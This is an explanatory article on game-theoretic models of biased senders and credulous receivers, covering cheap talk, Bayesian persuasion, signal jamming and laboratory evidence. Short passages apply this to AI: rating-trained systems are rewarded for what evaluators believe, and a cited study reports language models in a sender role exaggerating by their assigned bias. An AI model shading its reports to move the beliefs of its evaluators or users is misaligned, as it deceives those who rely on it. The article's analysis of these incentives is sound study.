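# Rational-receiver models and human credulity: how far biased senders mislead their audiences

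## Biased senders, receivers and two kinds of error

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that deals with informed parties who have a stake in what their audience concludes, such as a car seller who wants a high price or a stock analyst who may also want the company's banking business. In the standard theory, which began with *Strategic Information Transmission* by Crawford and Sobel (1982), a listener who knows the speaker's motives allows for them. The motives reduce how much she learns but, contrary to common sense, do not push her beliefs in a predictable direction. Experiments support this only in part, because many real listeners do not allow enough for the speaker's motives.

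The same question arises for AI systems. Developers train many of them on ratings from human evaluators, so the reward depends on what an evaluator believes about an output, whether or not the belief is true. How much harm this does depends on how well evaluators and users correct for the incentive it creates.

### A seller, a buyer and a car

In a hypothetical used-car market, half the cars are sound and worth $6,000, and half have a hidden fault and are worth $3,000. Only the seller knows which kind he has. The seller is called the sender, the buyer is the receiver, and the car's true worth is the state, x. The buyer wants to offer exactly x. The seller wants an offer $2,000 above x, but no higher, because the buyer would then come back to complain. This $2,000 gap between the action the sender wants and the action that is best for the receiver is the bias, b.

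In laboratory games, the payoff formula sets the sender's bias. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) showed only the sender a number, which could be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The receiver then chose an action. The receiver earned most when the action equalled the number, and the sender earned most when it was higher by a fixed amount, the bias. With a bias of 4 and a true number of 3, an action of 3 earned the receiver 110 points and the sender about 40, while an action of 7 earned the receiver about 40 and the sender 110.

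In the car example, the seller says either "it's sound" or "it has a fault". He can say either for free and the buyer cannot check it, so his statement is cheap talk. If he could only show or withhold a genuine inspection report, he could stay silent but not lie, and economists would call this verifiable disclosure.

A strategy is a complete rule of behaviour. The seller's strategy covers what to say about each kind of car, and the buyer's covers what to offer after each thing the seller might say. Suppose every seller with a sound car calls it sound, and half the sellers with a faulty car do too. The other half dislike lying enough to admit the fault.

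Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, and here the buyer can apply it by counting. Out of 100 cars, 50 are sound, and all 50 of their sellers say "sound". The other 50 are faulty, and 25 of their sellers also say "sound". So 75 sellers say "sound", 50 of them truthfully, and the chance that one of their cars is sound is 50/75, or two-thirds. The buyer's best estimate of the car's value is therefore two-thirds of $6,000 plus one-third of $3,000, or $5,000.

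These strategies form an equilibrium because neither party could do better by changing strategy alone. The buyer's $5,000 is the right response to how sellers actually use the word. A lying seller with a $3,000 car gets the $5,000 he hoped for. The owner of a sound car prefers $5,000 to the $3,000 that a confession would bring, and the honest sellers dislike lying too much to do it.

### What a rational receiver has to get right

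The buyer who offers $5,000 is a rational receiver, meaning that she knows the sender's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule. To do this, she has to know the seller's incentives and the strategy they produce, which here is that half the sellers with faulty cars lie. She also has to work out that this lying rate justifies a discount of $1,000.

This is a lot to ask, as a theorem from game theory illustrates. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that two players' expectations about each other form an equilibrium if each knows both sets of payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. The paper's examples show that the result fails if any of these conditions is dropped, though players can still reach equilibrium by chance. The theorem concerns games without a hidden state like x, so it applies to sellers and buyers only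 by analogy.

The easiest failure to picture is a receiver who doesn't know the sender's incentives. Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026), in *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, mention investors who read stock tips online without knowing whether the tipster holds the stock. A rational receiver can allow for this uncertainty if she knows the right odds. For example, if she knows that a third of tipsters have no stake, she can factor that into how much she trusts a tip.

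Receivers who know a sender's incentive may still misjudge how it will affect what the sender does. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021) describes an experiment in which some senders earned more when receivers rated them as truthful. This incentive made their messages less truthful, because they tailored them to what they thought receivers of each political party already believed. The receivers did not anticipate this.

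Eyster and Rabin (2005) built a general model of this kind of lapse in *Cursed Equilibrium*. Their players correctly predict how often others take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. Such a buyer knows that 75 in 100 sellers say "sound", but does not connect the word with the car's condition. The degree of neglect, χ, is the weight from 0 to 1 that a receiver gives to the belief that the sender's behaviour carries no information.

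The lapse can lead to losses even when everyone knows the payoffs. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) describes a game in which a trade goes ahead only if both players accept it. The second player knows that the state is one of two equally likely cases. She loses 1 from the trade in the first case and gains 3 in the second. The first player can tell the cases apart and accepts only in the case where the second player loses, so the second player should decline. A fully cursed second player instead assumes that the first player accepts half the time in either case. She sees a quarter chance of losing 1 and a quarter chance of gaining 3, so she expects to gain 0.5 on average and accepts.

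Cohen and Li think people make this mistake mainly about events they have to imagine. If the second player first sees the other accept, the inference becomes much easier, and in their version of the model the trade disappears. That is encouraging for receivers of spoken claims, who hear what the sender says. But receivers can still make mistakes after seeing the sender's move. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, let senders reveal or withhold a number from 1 to 5. Receivers who saw that a sender had withheld the number still overestimated it, at least without repeated feedback. Their guesses were in line with their stated beliefs about senders, which were too trusting, so much of the error came from what they expected senders to do.

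People can also get the inference wrong when they know the rule that determines what they see. In an experiment in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke 2020), participants estimated the average of six numbers drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number, guessed whether the average was above or below 100, and then saw all the remaining numbers on the side of their guess (and at least three numbers in all). They knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it.

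Suppose a participant sees 130, guesses "above 100", and then sees 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. The two missing numbers must be below 100, where the possible values average 70, so the best estimate for all six is 110. A substantial fraction of participants simply averaged the visible numbers. Reminding participants of the unseen numbers cut this neglect by about half, which suggests that many had not thought of them at all. The numbers came from a computer, so misjudged motives cannot explain the result.

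Knapp and Stelzeneder tested whether giving receivers the missing knowledge would reduce their errors. Each sender had an envelope containing either $5 or nothing, and earned $3 if the receiver opened it. When asked what they would do with an empty envelope, 57% of senders chose to label it as full. Some receivers learned this lying rate, some got a slider that converted any guess about the rate into the correct probability, and some got both. None of these aids significantly reduced errors across the 365 receivers, so people can evidently have both the lying rate and a tool for the calculation and still not use them well. Some aids did help men, highly educated people and those who scored well on a test of reflective thinking, but subgroup results like these deserve caution.

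### Imprecision and systematic error

A receiver's error is her estimate minus x. Squaring the errors and averaging them gives the mean squared error, a standard measure of how wrong she is overall, and it splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = variance of the error + (average error)²

The variance measures imprecision, the scatter of her errors around their average. The other part comes from systematic error, a tendency to be wrong in a predictable direction.

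Three buyers who hear the word "sound" show how the parts of the error can differ. The credulous buyer takes the word at face value and believes what she would if only owners of sound cars used it. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines credulity in much this way. Another buyer treats the word as noise (χ = 1) and values the car at the average worth of all cars. The figures are in thousands of dollars, squared where the measure requires it.

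| Buyer | Estimate | Average error | Variance | Squared average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Credulous | 6 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ignores the word | 4.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The rational buyer's estimate is $1,000 too low two times in three and $2,000 too high one time in three, so its average error is zero. The imprecision is the same for all three buyers because "sound" covers both kinds of car, and no buyer can tell from the word which kind it is.

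A buyer who ignores the seller's word ends up too pessimistic, while a credulous buyer ends up too optimistic. The literature calls both naive, so the label alone does not indicate the direction of the error. For example, a buyer who ignores a seller's choice to withhold a bad report is too optimistic.

The distortion in "sound" is $1,000, the gap between its face value and its correct reading. The uncorrected share is the fraction of that gap that a receiver fails to subtract, so a buyer who estimates $5,400 leaves 40% uncorrected. A crowd's average estimate is also $5,400 if 40% of its members believe everything and 60% correct in full, so the average alone can't be used to tell the two cases apart. In the mixed crowd, the 40% who believe everything are the credulous share, α. Data on individuals suggest that crowds are mixed, at least where the problem is missing information. Jin and colleagues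 estimated that most of their receivers were either almost fully naive about withheld numbers or hardly naive at all. Enke found that 60% of participants most often gave either the Bayesian response or one that showed complete neglect.

In equilibrium, the buyer's average error after every message must be zero. If "sound" led her to offer $1,000 too much on average, she could do better by offering $1,000 less whenever she heard it, so her original offer would not be a best response. The estimate that minimises squared error after a message m is E[x | m], the average of x across all the cases in which senders use m, so her errors in those cases average zero. The scatter in her errors remains because she cannot tell which of the "sound" cars are faulty.

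That is why theorists say that the only effect of bias is to reduce the information the receiver gets. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender knows the true value of some quantity but reports only a range that contains it. The report can be more informative when the sender's and receiver's interests are closer. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, call the incentive to deceive a rational receiver "self-defeating".

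A rational buyer can still pay $5,000 for a $3,000 car. Anyone who knew about the fault could have predicted that she would overpay, but she could not, and an error counts as systematic only if it is predictable from the information the receiver has. Whether the seller deceived her depends partly on the definition. Kartik and colleagues reserve "deception" for exploiting false beliefs, as distinct from merely imprecise ones, and hold that such beliefs cannot survive in equilibrium. Sobel calls a message deceptive if another available message would have left the receiver closer to the truth, so even a rational receiver who knows the odds will sometimes be deceived. Both accounts agree that such a receiver is right on average but wrong in some particular cases.

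### From incentive to harm

A source can have an incentive to shape beliefs without trying to shape them, try without causing a false belief, and cause a false belief without causing a harmful decision. People discussing biased sources tend to conflate these four things.

In Knapp and Stelzeneder's experiment, every sender with an empty envelope stood to gain by lying, but 43% did not lie. Senders who do try to influence a receiver may also do it badly. In *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, Ballyk (2025) studied senders who shared the receiver's interests but whom the receiver distrusted. Most communicated sub-optimally, mainly because they did not think through how a wary person would respond.

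An attempt to mislead may also fail to change anyone's beliefs. Sobel's example is puffery, where sellers inflate their claims but buyers expect this and fully discount the exaggeration, so the lies deceive nobody. Conversely, a listener can draw a false conclusion from a true statement.

A false belief does damage only if it changes what someone does. The credulous buyer values the car at $6,000 when the right value is $5,000. If the asking price is $4,500, she and the rational buyer both buy, and at $6,500 neither does. Her mistake matters only if the price is between $5,000 and $6,000. Sobel reports that the US Federal Trade Commission's definition of deception similarly requires a material effect on the consumer. People can also hold correct beliefs and act on them badly, and *Errors in strategic reasoning* (Eyster, 2019) treats failure to respond well to one's beliefs as a separate error.

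Receivers can also be harmed without making a systematic error. The rational buyer who pays $5,000 for a faulty car loses $2,000 that she would have kept had the seller been honest. So counting the people who made bad purchases after hearing biased claims does not show how many of them were credulous. To find that out, an experimenter has to compare their beliefs with what a rational receiver would have concluded from the same message.

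## How a rational receiver discounts a biased claim

The car buyer could work out how far to trust the word "sound" because she knew that half the owners of faulty cars would admit the fault. The problem is harder when every sender says whatever serves him best and can do so without penalty, because the receiver must then judge his statements from his incentives alone. Crawford and Sobel solved this problem, and a simple version of their model needs only school algebra.

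In this version, the state x is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The sender sees x and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action, a. The receiver loses (a − x)², so she wants the action to equal x. The sender loses (a − x − b)², so he wants it to equal x + b. Both know b.

### Why exact reports break down

Suppose b is 0.12 and the receiver believes any number she hears. A sender who sees 0.50 will report 0.62. The receiver can predict this, so she starts subtracting 0.12 from every report. The sender then reports 0.74, so that she still arrives at 0.62. If she subtracts 0.24, he adds 0.36. Whatever she subtracts, he has a reason to add 0.12 more than that, so there is no equilibrium in which she learns x exactly.

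The argument relies on the sender being able to lie by a small amount. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives an example where x can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the bias is 3/16. If the receiver trusted him, a sender who saw 0 could claim 1/4 and get an action only 1/16 above the one he wants. The truth would get him an action 3/16 below it, so he lies. With a bias below 1/8, the same lie would overshoot by more than the truth falls short, so he would be honest. On a continuous scale, he could always find a lie small enough to be worth telling.

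### Why messages turn into intervals

The sender can still tell the truth coarsely. Suppose the receiver responds to his messages with one of two actions, a low one and a high one. He sends the message that leads to whichever action is closer to x + b, so he chooses the low action when x is below some cutoff and the high action when x is above it. The same reasoning works for three actions or ten. Whatever words the sender uses, each message covers an interval of values. The receiver learns only which interval x is in, and her best action is the midpoint of that interval.

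The number of intervals is limited. At a cutoff, the sender's and receiver's preferred actions both lie between the two neighbouring actions. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, uses this to show that neighbouring actions must be at least as far apart as the two players' preferred actions, which here means at least b.

The cutoffs also determine how long the intervals are. Call a cutoff t, the length of the interval below it L, and the length of the interval above it M. The receiver's two actions are the midpoints, t − L/2 and t + M/2. A sender who sees exactly t wants t + b, so the lower action falls short of his wishes by L/2 + b and the upper one overshoots them by M/2 − b. He must be indifferent between the two, or else senders just to one side of the cutoff would switch messages. So:

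L/2 + b = M/2 − b, which gives M = L + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it, so high claims are vaguer than low ones. The sender is always tempted to overstate, but the next message up covers so many high values that the receiver's response to it would overshoot even what he wants.

When b is 0.12, the second interval is 0.48 longer than the first. Their lengths add up to 1, so if the first has length L, then L + (L + 0.48) = 1, and L is 0.26. The sender in effect tells the receiver whether x is in [0, 0.26] or in [0.26, 1], and she responds with 0.13 or 0.63. A sender at the cutoff wants 0.26 + 0.12 = 0.38, which is 0.25 from either action. A third interval won't fit, because the extra lengths alone (0.48 and 0.96) would come to more than 1.

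The receiver's mean squared error within an interval of length L is L²/12. She faces that interval with probability L, so it adds L³/12 to her expected loss:

0.26³/12 + 0.74³/12 ≈ 0.035

If she had heard nothing, she would have chosen 0.5 every time and lost 1/12, or about 0.083, on average. The sender's vague messages remove more than half of that loss. As in any equilibrium, her errors after each message average zero, but individual errors can be large. Her choice of 0.63 is far too high when x is 0.30 and far too low when x is 0.95.

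*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The last column below compares the receiver's loss with her loss if she heard nothing.

| Bias b | Intervals | Receiver's expected loss | Loss removed by talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 68% |
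| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 58% |

Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two intervals won't fit and talk conveys nothing.

This hurts the sender too. Wolitzky shows that the sender's expected loss is the receiver's loss plus b², so he also wants her to be well informed. With a bias of 0.12, he loses about 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium. If he could bind himself to tell the exact truth, he would lose only 0.014. His bias also doesn't raise the receiver's average action, which is 0.5, the same as if he were honest.

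Another equilibrium, which theorists call babbling, is always possible. The sender talks at random and the receiver ignores every message, so neither can gain by changing alone. There is a reasonable argument for expecting a more informative equilibrium. Under babbling the action is always 0.5, while a sender who sees x = 0 wants 0.12, so he would rather prove that x is 0 and get an action of 0. Wolitzky finds it natural that the receiver would believe this confession, since the sender's bias runs upwards. In the two-interval equilibrium this sender already gets 0.13, so he has no reason to confess. In this version of the model, only the most informative equilibrium meets that condition. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the original proof of the general theorem on these equilibria, but the theorem is sound.

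Talk also conveys nothing when the sender wants the same thing whatever the truth is. An unscrupulous car seller who wants the highest price will say whatever brings the highest offer, whether the car is good or bad. Sobel therefore lists product quality among the subjects on which cheap talk fails. But even this seller can be informative about a question if he has no stake in the answer. Wolitzky retells an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so he can credibly say which is better. Doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain.

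### Exaggeration and the discount for it

In these equilibria the words are arbitrary, so the model doesn't explain why real sellers exaggerate. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost of lying that rises with the size of the lie. This cost could come from the risk of an audit, the work of faking the figures or a dislike of lying. Senders then almost always exaggerate, and the receiver expects this and marks their claims down. A sender can't avoid the discount by being honest, because the receiver would mark down an honest report too and conclude that x is lower than it is.

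Kartik applies this to stock analysts whose employers also do business with the companies the analysts rate. The more an analyst's pay depends on accuracy, the closer the recommendations come to the truth. When senders lose little by lying, many of them make the highest claim the scale allows. The receiver can't tell these senders apart, so she can be right about them only on average.

Language models in the sender's role exaggerate in a simpler way. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the state x, the bias b and the payoff rules, and asked each for a message. The models mostly reported x + b. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of x + b. A statistical receiver, fitted to the models' messages and the true states, subtracted the bias and recovered x, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. This receiver learned from a large record of true answers, which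 few users of an AI adviser have. The messages held enough information for a full correction, but the experiment doesn't show whether a person would make it.

### Why people manipulate when nobody is fooled

Often the receiver judges a performance figure that the sender can influence, such as a sales record or a test score. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, studied managers whose future wages depend on how able they seem, and who can take unseen actions to improve today's results. The observer sees

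y = x + m + noise

where x is the manager's ability and m is whatever he has added. Economists call this signal jamming. In the original model m is extra work, which may be useful to the firm, and Holmström found that career motives can do good as well as harm. Here m will stand for pure manipulation, which makes the effect on beliefs easier to see.

Suppose ability averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The manager knows no more about his own ability than the observer does. She subtracts the manipulation she expects, m*, and then moves from the average part of the way towards the result:

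estimate = 50 + w(y − m* − 50)

The weight on the signal, w, is the variance of ability divided by the sum of the variances of ability and noise. Here w is 100/125, or 0.8.

Now suppose the manager earns 1 for each point of the observer's estimate, and manipulating his score by m points costs him m²/20. One more point of manipulation raises the estimate by 0.8 and costs him about m/10, so he chooses m = 8. The observer doesn't see the manipulation, but she can solve the same problem, so she subtracts 8 from his score. A manager of average ability scores 58 on average, and she rates him at 50.

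He gives up 3.2 by manipulating and gains nothing, yet he would do worse by stopping. If he didn't manipulate, he would score 50 on average, she would still subtract 8, and her estimate would fall to 43.6. He would lose 6.4 to save 3.2. Both might prefer that she expect no manipulation, but that expectation would be wrong, because he would then add 8 points to gain 6.4 while giving up only 3.2.

The incentive is strongest early in a career, when the observer knows least. Each new result gets less weight as the record grows, so there is less to gain from manipulating it. With these figures, the first result gets a weight of 0.8, the second 0.44 and the third 0.31. If ability keeps changing, the observer never finishes learning about it and the incentive never disappears. Heinsalu's (2018) *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* corrected some of the model's mathematics without changing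 its qualitative results.

Unlike the receiver in cheap talk, who gets less information when the speaker is biased, this observer learns as much about ability as she would without any manipulation. The harm is the manager's wasted effort. This holds exactly only if she knows how hard he finds it to manipulate. If some managers find it easier than others and she can't tell who they are, she can only subtract the average amount of manipulation. She then overrates the skilled manipulators and underrates the scrupulous managers, although her errors still cancel across the group.

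### What happens when the observer subtracts too little

Suppose the observer expects some manipulation but underestimates it. If the uncorrected share is u, she subtracts only (1 − u)m. The remainder, um, stays in the score and looks to her like ability. It enters her estimate with weight w, so:

average error = weight on the signal × uncorrected share × manipulation

In the example, an observer who leaves 40% of the bias uncorrected overrates managers by 0.8 × 0.4 × 8 = 2.56 points on average. One who takes the score at face value overrates them by 6.4 points, and one who corrects fully has no systematic error.

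Any of the three factors can bring the systematic error to zero, but doing it through the weight means losing the information in the score. An observer who ignores the score avoids the manipulation, but her mean squared error is 100, the full variance of ability. In this example, a fully credulous observer who uses the score does better, with a mean squared error of about 61, of which 20 comes from imprecision and 41 from the systematic error.

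Relying less on a signal reduces the observer's error in two ways, because each uncorrected point moves her estimate less and the manager manipulates less. If she halves the weight to 0.4, he manipulates by only 4 points, and with 40% of that uncorrected, her error falls from 2.56 to 0.64. Her credulity doesn't affect how much he manipulates. She subtracts a fixed number, so at the original weight, one more point of manipulation still raises her estimate by 0.8. In models where some receivers simply believe what a sender tells them, credulity does change how much the sender exaggerates.

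Like the credulous car buyer's mistake, this error matters only if it changes a decision. A firm choosing between two managers who both inflate their ratings by 8 points will still prefer the better one, because it overrates both by the same amount. It will make mistakes if it hires everyone rated above 60, or if it compares a manager who inflated their rating with one who had no chance to.

### Steering a rational receiver's decisions

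When a receiver corrects fully for a sender's bias, the sender can't shift her average belief in his favor, but he can still shift her actions. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both kinds of mistake equally. She therefore convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

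Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30 defendants in 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant then has a 30/60 chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people in 100, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

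The receiver's beliefs contain no systematic error. She thinks a flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and half of them are. She is certain that unflagged defendants are innocent, and they all are. Her average belief is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%, or 30%, which equals her prior. Bayes' rule always requires this equality, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that it imposes no other restriction. A sender who can design the evidence freely can therefore produce any distribution of beliefs with that average.

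The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting once her belief in the defendant's guilt reaches 50%. Raising her belief to 90% would not help him further, so he chooses an investigation that incriminates some innocent defendants along with the guilty, leaving her belief just high enough to convict. If her action instead rose in proportion to her belief, as a buyer's offer might, the evidence would raise it in some cases and lower it in others. The average action would stay the same, so he would gain nothing.

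The judge doesn't gain anything either. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70 defendants in 100. With the prosecutor's test, she is right about the 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70. She still makes 30 mistakes, but now she convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones.

All of this depends on the prosecutor's commitment to choose the test before he knows the result and then report whatever it finds. If he could say what he liked afterwards, he would call every defendant guilty, the judge would ignore him and he would get no convictions. Wolitzky cautions that assuming commitment is often inappropriate. The assumption suits a sender who has to publish the results of a study he designed, but not an adviser who chooses his words after seeing the facts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues place AI advisers in the second group because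 these systems usually respond after seeing the relevant information and can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders could verify.

The design also depends on the prosecutor knowing the judge's starting belief. If she privately believed that 25% of defendants were guilty instead of 30%, a flag would raise her belief only to about 44%, and she would acquit everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a less experienced prosecutor who knows only how often the court convicts, and asks which kinds of evidence would still serve him well. The prosecutor also needs to know how the judge reasons, since mistakes in updating can change the sender's best strategy, as *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes.

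### Senders whose motives nobody knows

A receiver who doesn't know a particular sender's motives can still allow for the chance that the sender is biased, as with the anonymous stock tipsters. But Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, show that she may never learn the truth, even if she hears infinitely many messages and reasons without error.

In one model, the state is either 0 or 1. The sender gets a long series of private signals about it, each of which is right 75% of the time, and sends a message after each one. A good sender wants the receiver to act on the truth and passes on the signals as they are. A malevolent sender wants her to do the opposite and reverses every signal. If 75% of the messages are 1 over time, either the state is 1 and the sender is good, or the state is 0 and the sender is malevolent. Both cases produce the same pattern of messages, so more messages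 won't help the receiver tell them apart.

The receiver's conclusion then depends on her initial beliefs. Suppose she thinks the sender is 80% likely to be good and the two states are equally likely. After any number of messages, she will be 80% sure that the state is 1. Another receiver trusts the sender just as much but initially gives state 1 only a 10% chance. For her, the prior probability that the sender is good and the state is 1 is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, while the prior probability that the sender is malevolent and the other state holds is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. She ends up 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 31% sure that the state is 1. Both receivers reason correctly from the same evidence, but more messages will never bring them to agree.

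A sender who wants the receiver to choose 1, whatever the truth, can ignore his signals and send a random stream in which 75% of the messages are 1. The receiver can't tell this stream from a good sender's reports in state 1. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a doctor who recommends a drug. Patients don't know whether the doctor is reporting the evidence faithfully or has a financial interest in their taking the drug.

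Less careful misinformation doesn't fool receivers in the long run. A dishonest sender who changed a tenth of his 0s to 1s, for example, would send 77.5% 1s in state 1 and 32.5% in state 0, and a receiver who knew his strategy could recognise either pattern. Cheng and Hsiaw prove that she learns the truth for certain, whoever the sender is, unless one type of sender sends pure noise or copies the pattern that another type would produce in a different state. They call such copying doublespeak. It can occur in equilibrium only if some senders are good, because otherwise there is no trust to exploit.

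Letting receivers pay for a fact-check doesn't remove doublespeak in this model, partly because some choose not to. A sender's concern for reputation can deter doublespeak, but sometimes the messages then carry no information.

These receivers aren't necessarily making a systematic error. If 80% of senders really are good and the states really are equally likely, then a receiver who is 80% sure will be right 80% of the time. The danger is greater if she has the odds wrong, because she will never learn the true odds from the messages. Cheng and Hsiaw find that when the sender is likely enough to be bad, receivers can even end up worse off than if they had ignored every message. A receiver who knew the true odds could avoid that loss by ignoring the messages, so it falls on people who trust senders more than they should.

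## How people treat biased claims in experiments and markets

Laboratory games can show whether people trust biased senders too much, because the experimenter knows the truth behind every message. To test Crawford and Sobel's theory, Cai and Wang had students in Los Angeles play its game, in which only the sender sees a number. The number was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely. The sender sent one of these numbers as his message, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. Missing the true number by 2 cut her earnings from 110 points to about 84. Both players knew the sender's bias. Roles changed at random, nobody met the same partner twice, and both players learned the true number after each round.

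With a bias of 0.5, the numbers are too far apart for the sender to gain by lying, so full honesty is an equilibrium. With a bias of 4, messages should convey no information, and the receiver should choose 5 whatever she hears. The biases in between allow partly informative messages. Each cell in the table gives the prediction from the most informative equilibrium, followed by the observed result. The middle three columns show correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

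| Bias | True number and message | Message and action | True number and action | Receiver's average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 110 / 102 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 95 / 94 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 87 / 84 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 | 72 / 66 |

As the theory predicts, a larger bias meant less communication. But at every bias above 0.5, messages carried more information than equilibrium allows and receivers relied on them more than they would in equilibrium, a pattern economists call overcommunication.

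The extra information helped receivers little. At biases of 1.2 and 2, their actions followed the truth slightly less closely than in equilibrium, because senders used the numbers in different ways. With a bias of 2, one sender might say 5 because the true number was 5, and another because it was 3.

### How far receivers were from the best reply

If senders reveal more than the theory predicts, receivers ought to trust them more, so overcommunication doesn't by itself show that receivers are credulous. Testing for credulity requires comparing what receivers did with what the messages really meant. Cai and Wang's data allow this comparison for the 580 rounds with a bias of 4.

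| Message | Times used | Average true number | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Receivers discounted high claims. After a message of 9, they chose 6.6 on average, but the right estimate was 6.0. Their largest error came after a message of 5, which many senders used when the true number was 1.

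Across all these rounds, the average message was 7.2, the average true number was 4.9 and the average action was 5.6. Senders therefore exaggerated by about 2.2, and receivers left about 0.6 of the exaggeration, or roughly 29%, uncorrected.

Receivers were right to think the messages were informative. Given how senders behaved, a receiver who made the best reply to each message would have earned about 77 points a round, compared with 72 for ignoring the messages and 58 for believing them all. Real receivers earned 66, less than if they had ignored the messages. Senders earned 37 points a round, more than the 29 predicted in equilibrium, so their incentive to exaggerate did not hurt them here.

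The size of the loss depends on how heavily the game penalizes large errors. When Cai and Wang ran two more sessions with milder penalties, receivers facing a bias of 4 earned about what equilibrium predicts. These receivers still relied on the messages far more than they would in equilibrium.

Receivers didn't improve much with experience either. In a session of 31 rounds with a bias of 4, they averaged 68 points in the first five rounds and 62 in the last six, with no clear trend in between. Cai and Wang contrast this with an earlier experiment by Blume and colleagues, whose receivers became less gullible. Those participants played 60 rounds, met the same opponents repeatedly and saw a summary of how everyone else had played.

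Receivers might also have been deferring to the sender as an expert. To test this, Cai and Wang made senders less expert by having the computer replace the number they were given with a random draw 10% of the time. Receivers relied on them about as much as before.

### Levels of strategic reasoning

The average uncorrected share of 29% doesn't show how many receivers were credulous. A level-k model classifies people by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 sender tells the truth, and a level-0 receiver believes him. A level-1 sender expects receivers to believe him, so he adds the bias to the true number. A level-1 receiver expects this and subtracts it. A level-2 sender expects her to subtract it, so he exaggerates further. With a bias of 4, he always says 9, and a level-2 receiver therefore ignores him.

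Cai and Wang applied this scheme to the 32 people in the 31-round session, and assigned a person to a type if it fitted more than 60% of their choices. As receivers, 3 people believed the messages, 3 subtracted the bias, 11 ignored the messages and 9 came close to the best reply. The other 6 fitted no type. This suggests that about one in ten were credulous, though some of the unclassified people may have been credulous part of the time. Only two people usually told the truth as senders, and both were among the three who believed the messages as receivers.

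Carelessness is a competing explanation. In a quantal response model, people have correct beliefs about each other but make random mistakes, and they make a mistake less often when they would lose more by it. Cai and Wang found that this model also reproduced the correlations fairly well, although it underestimated what senders earned. Their level-k model also needed a good deal of random behaviour to fit the data. Some of the apparent trust in the average results may therefore come from random mistakes.

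In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009) looked for more direct evidence by tracking senders' eyes. Their game used the numbers 1 to 5 and biases of 0, 1 and 2. With a bias of 2, messages should have been uninformative, but the correlations between true numbers, messages and actions were still around 0.3. The researchers classed 18% of senders as level 0, 25% as level 1, 25% as level 2 and the other 32% as more sophisticated.

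Senders spent about five times as long looking at the payoffs for the true number as at those for any other number. To predict a receiver's response, a sender should consider the other numbers too, because the receiver doesn't know which one is true. Senders also tended to look at the payoffs that mattered for the steps of reasoning their messages implied. A level-1 sender, for example, looked mainly at the payoffs if the receiver chose the true number or the true number plus the bias.

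Senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could mean that lying takes mental effort or that it feels bad. Guilt seems less likely to be the main reason for honesty, because the senders who looked more at receivers' payoffs told bigger lies.

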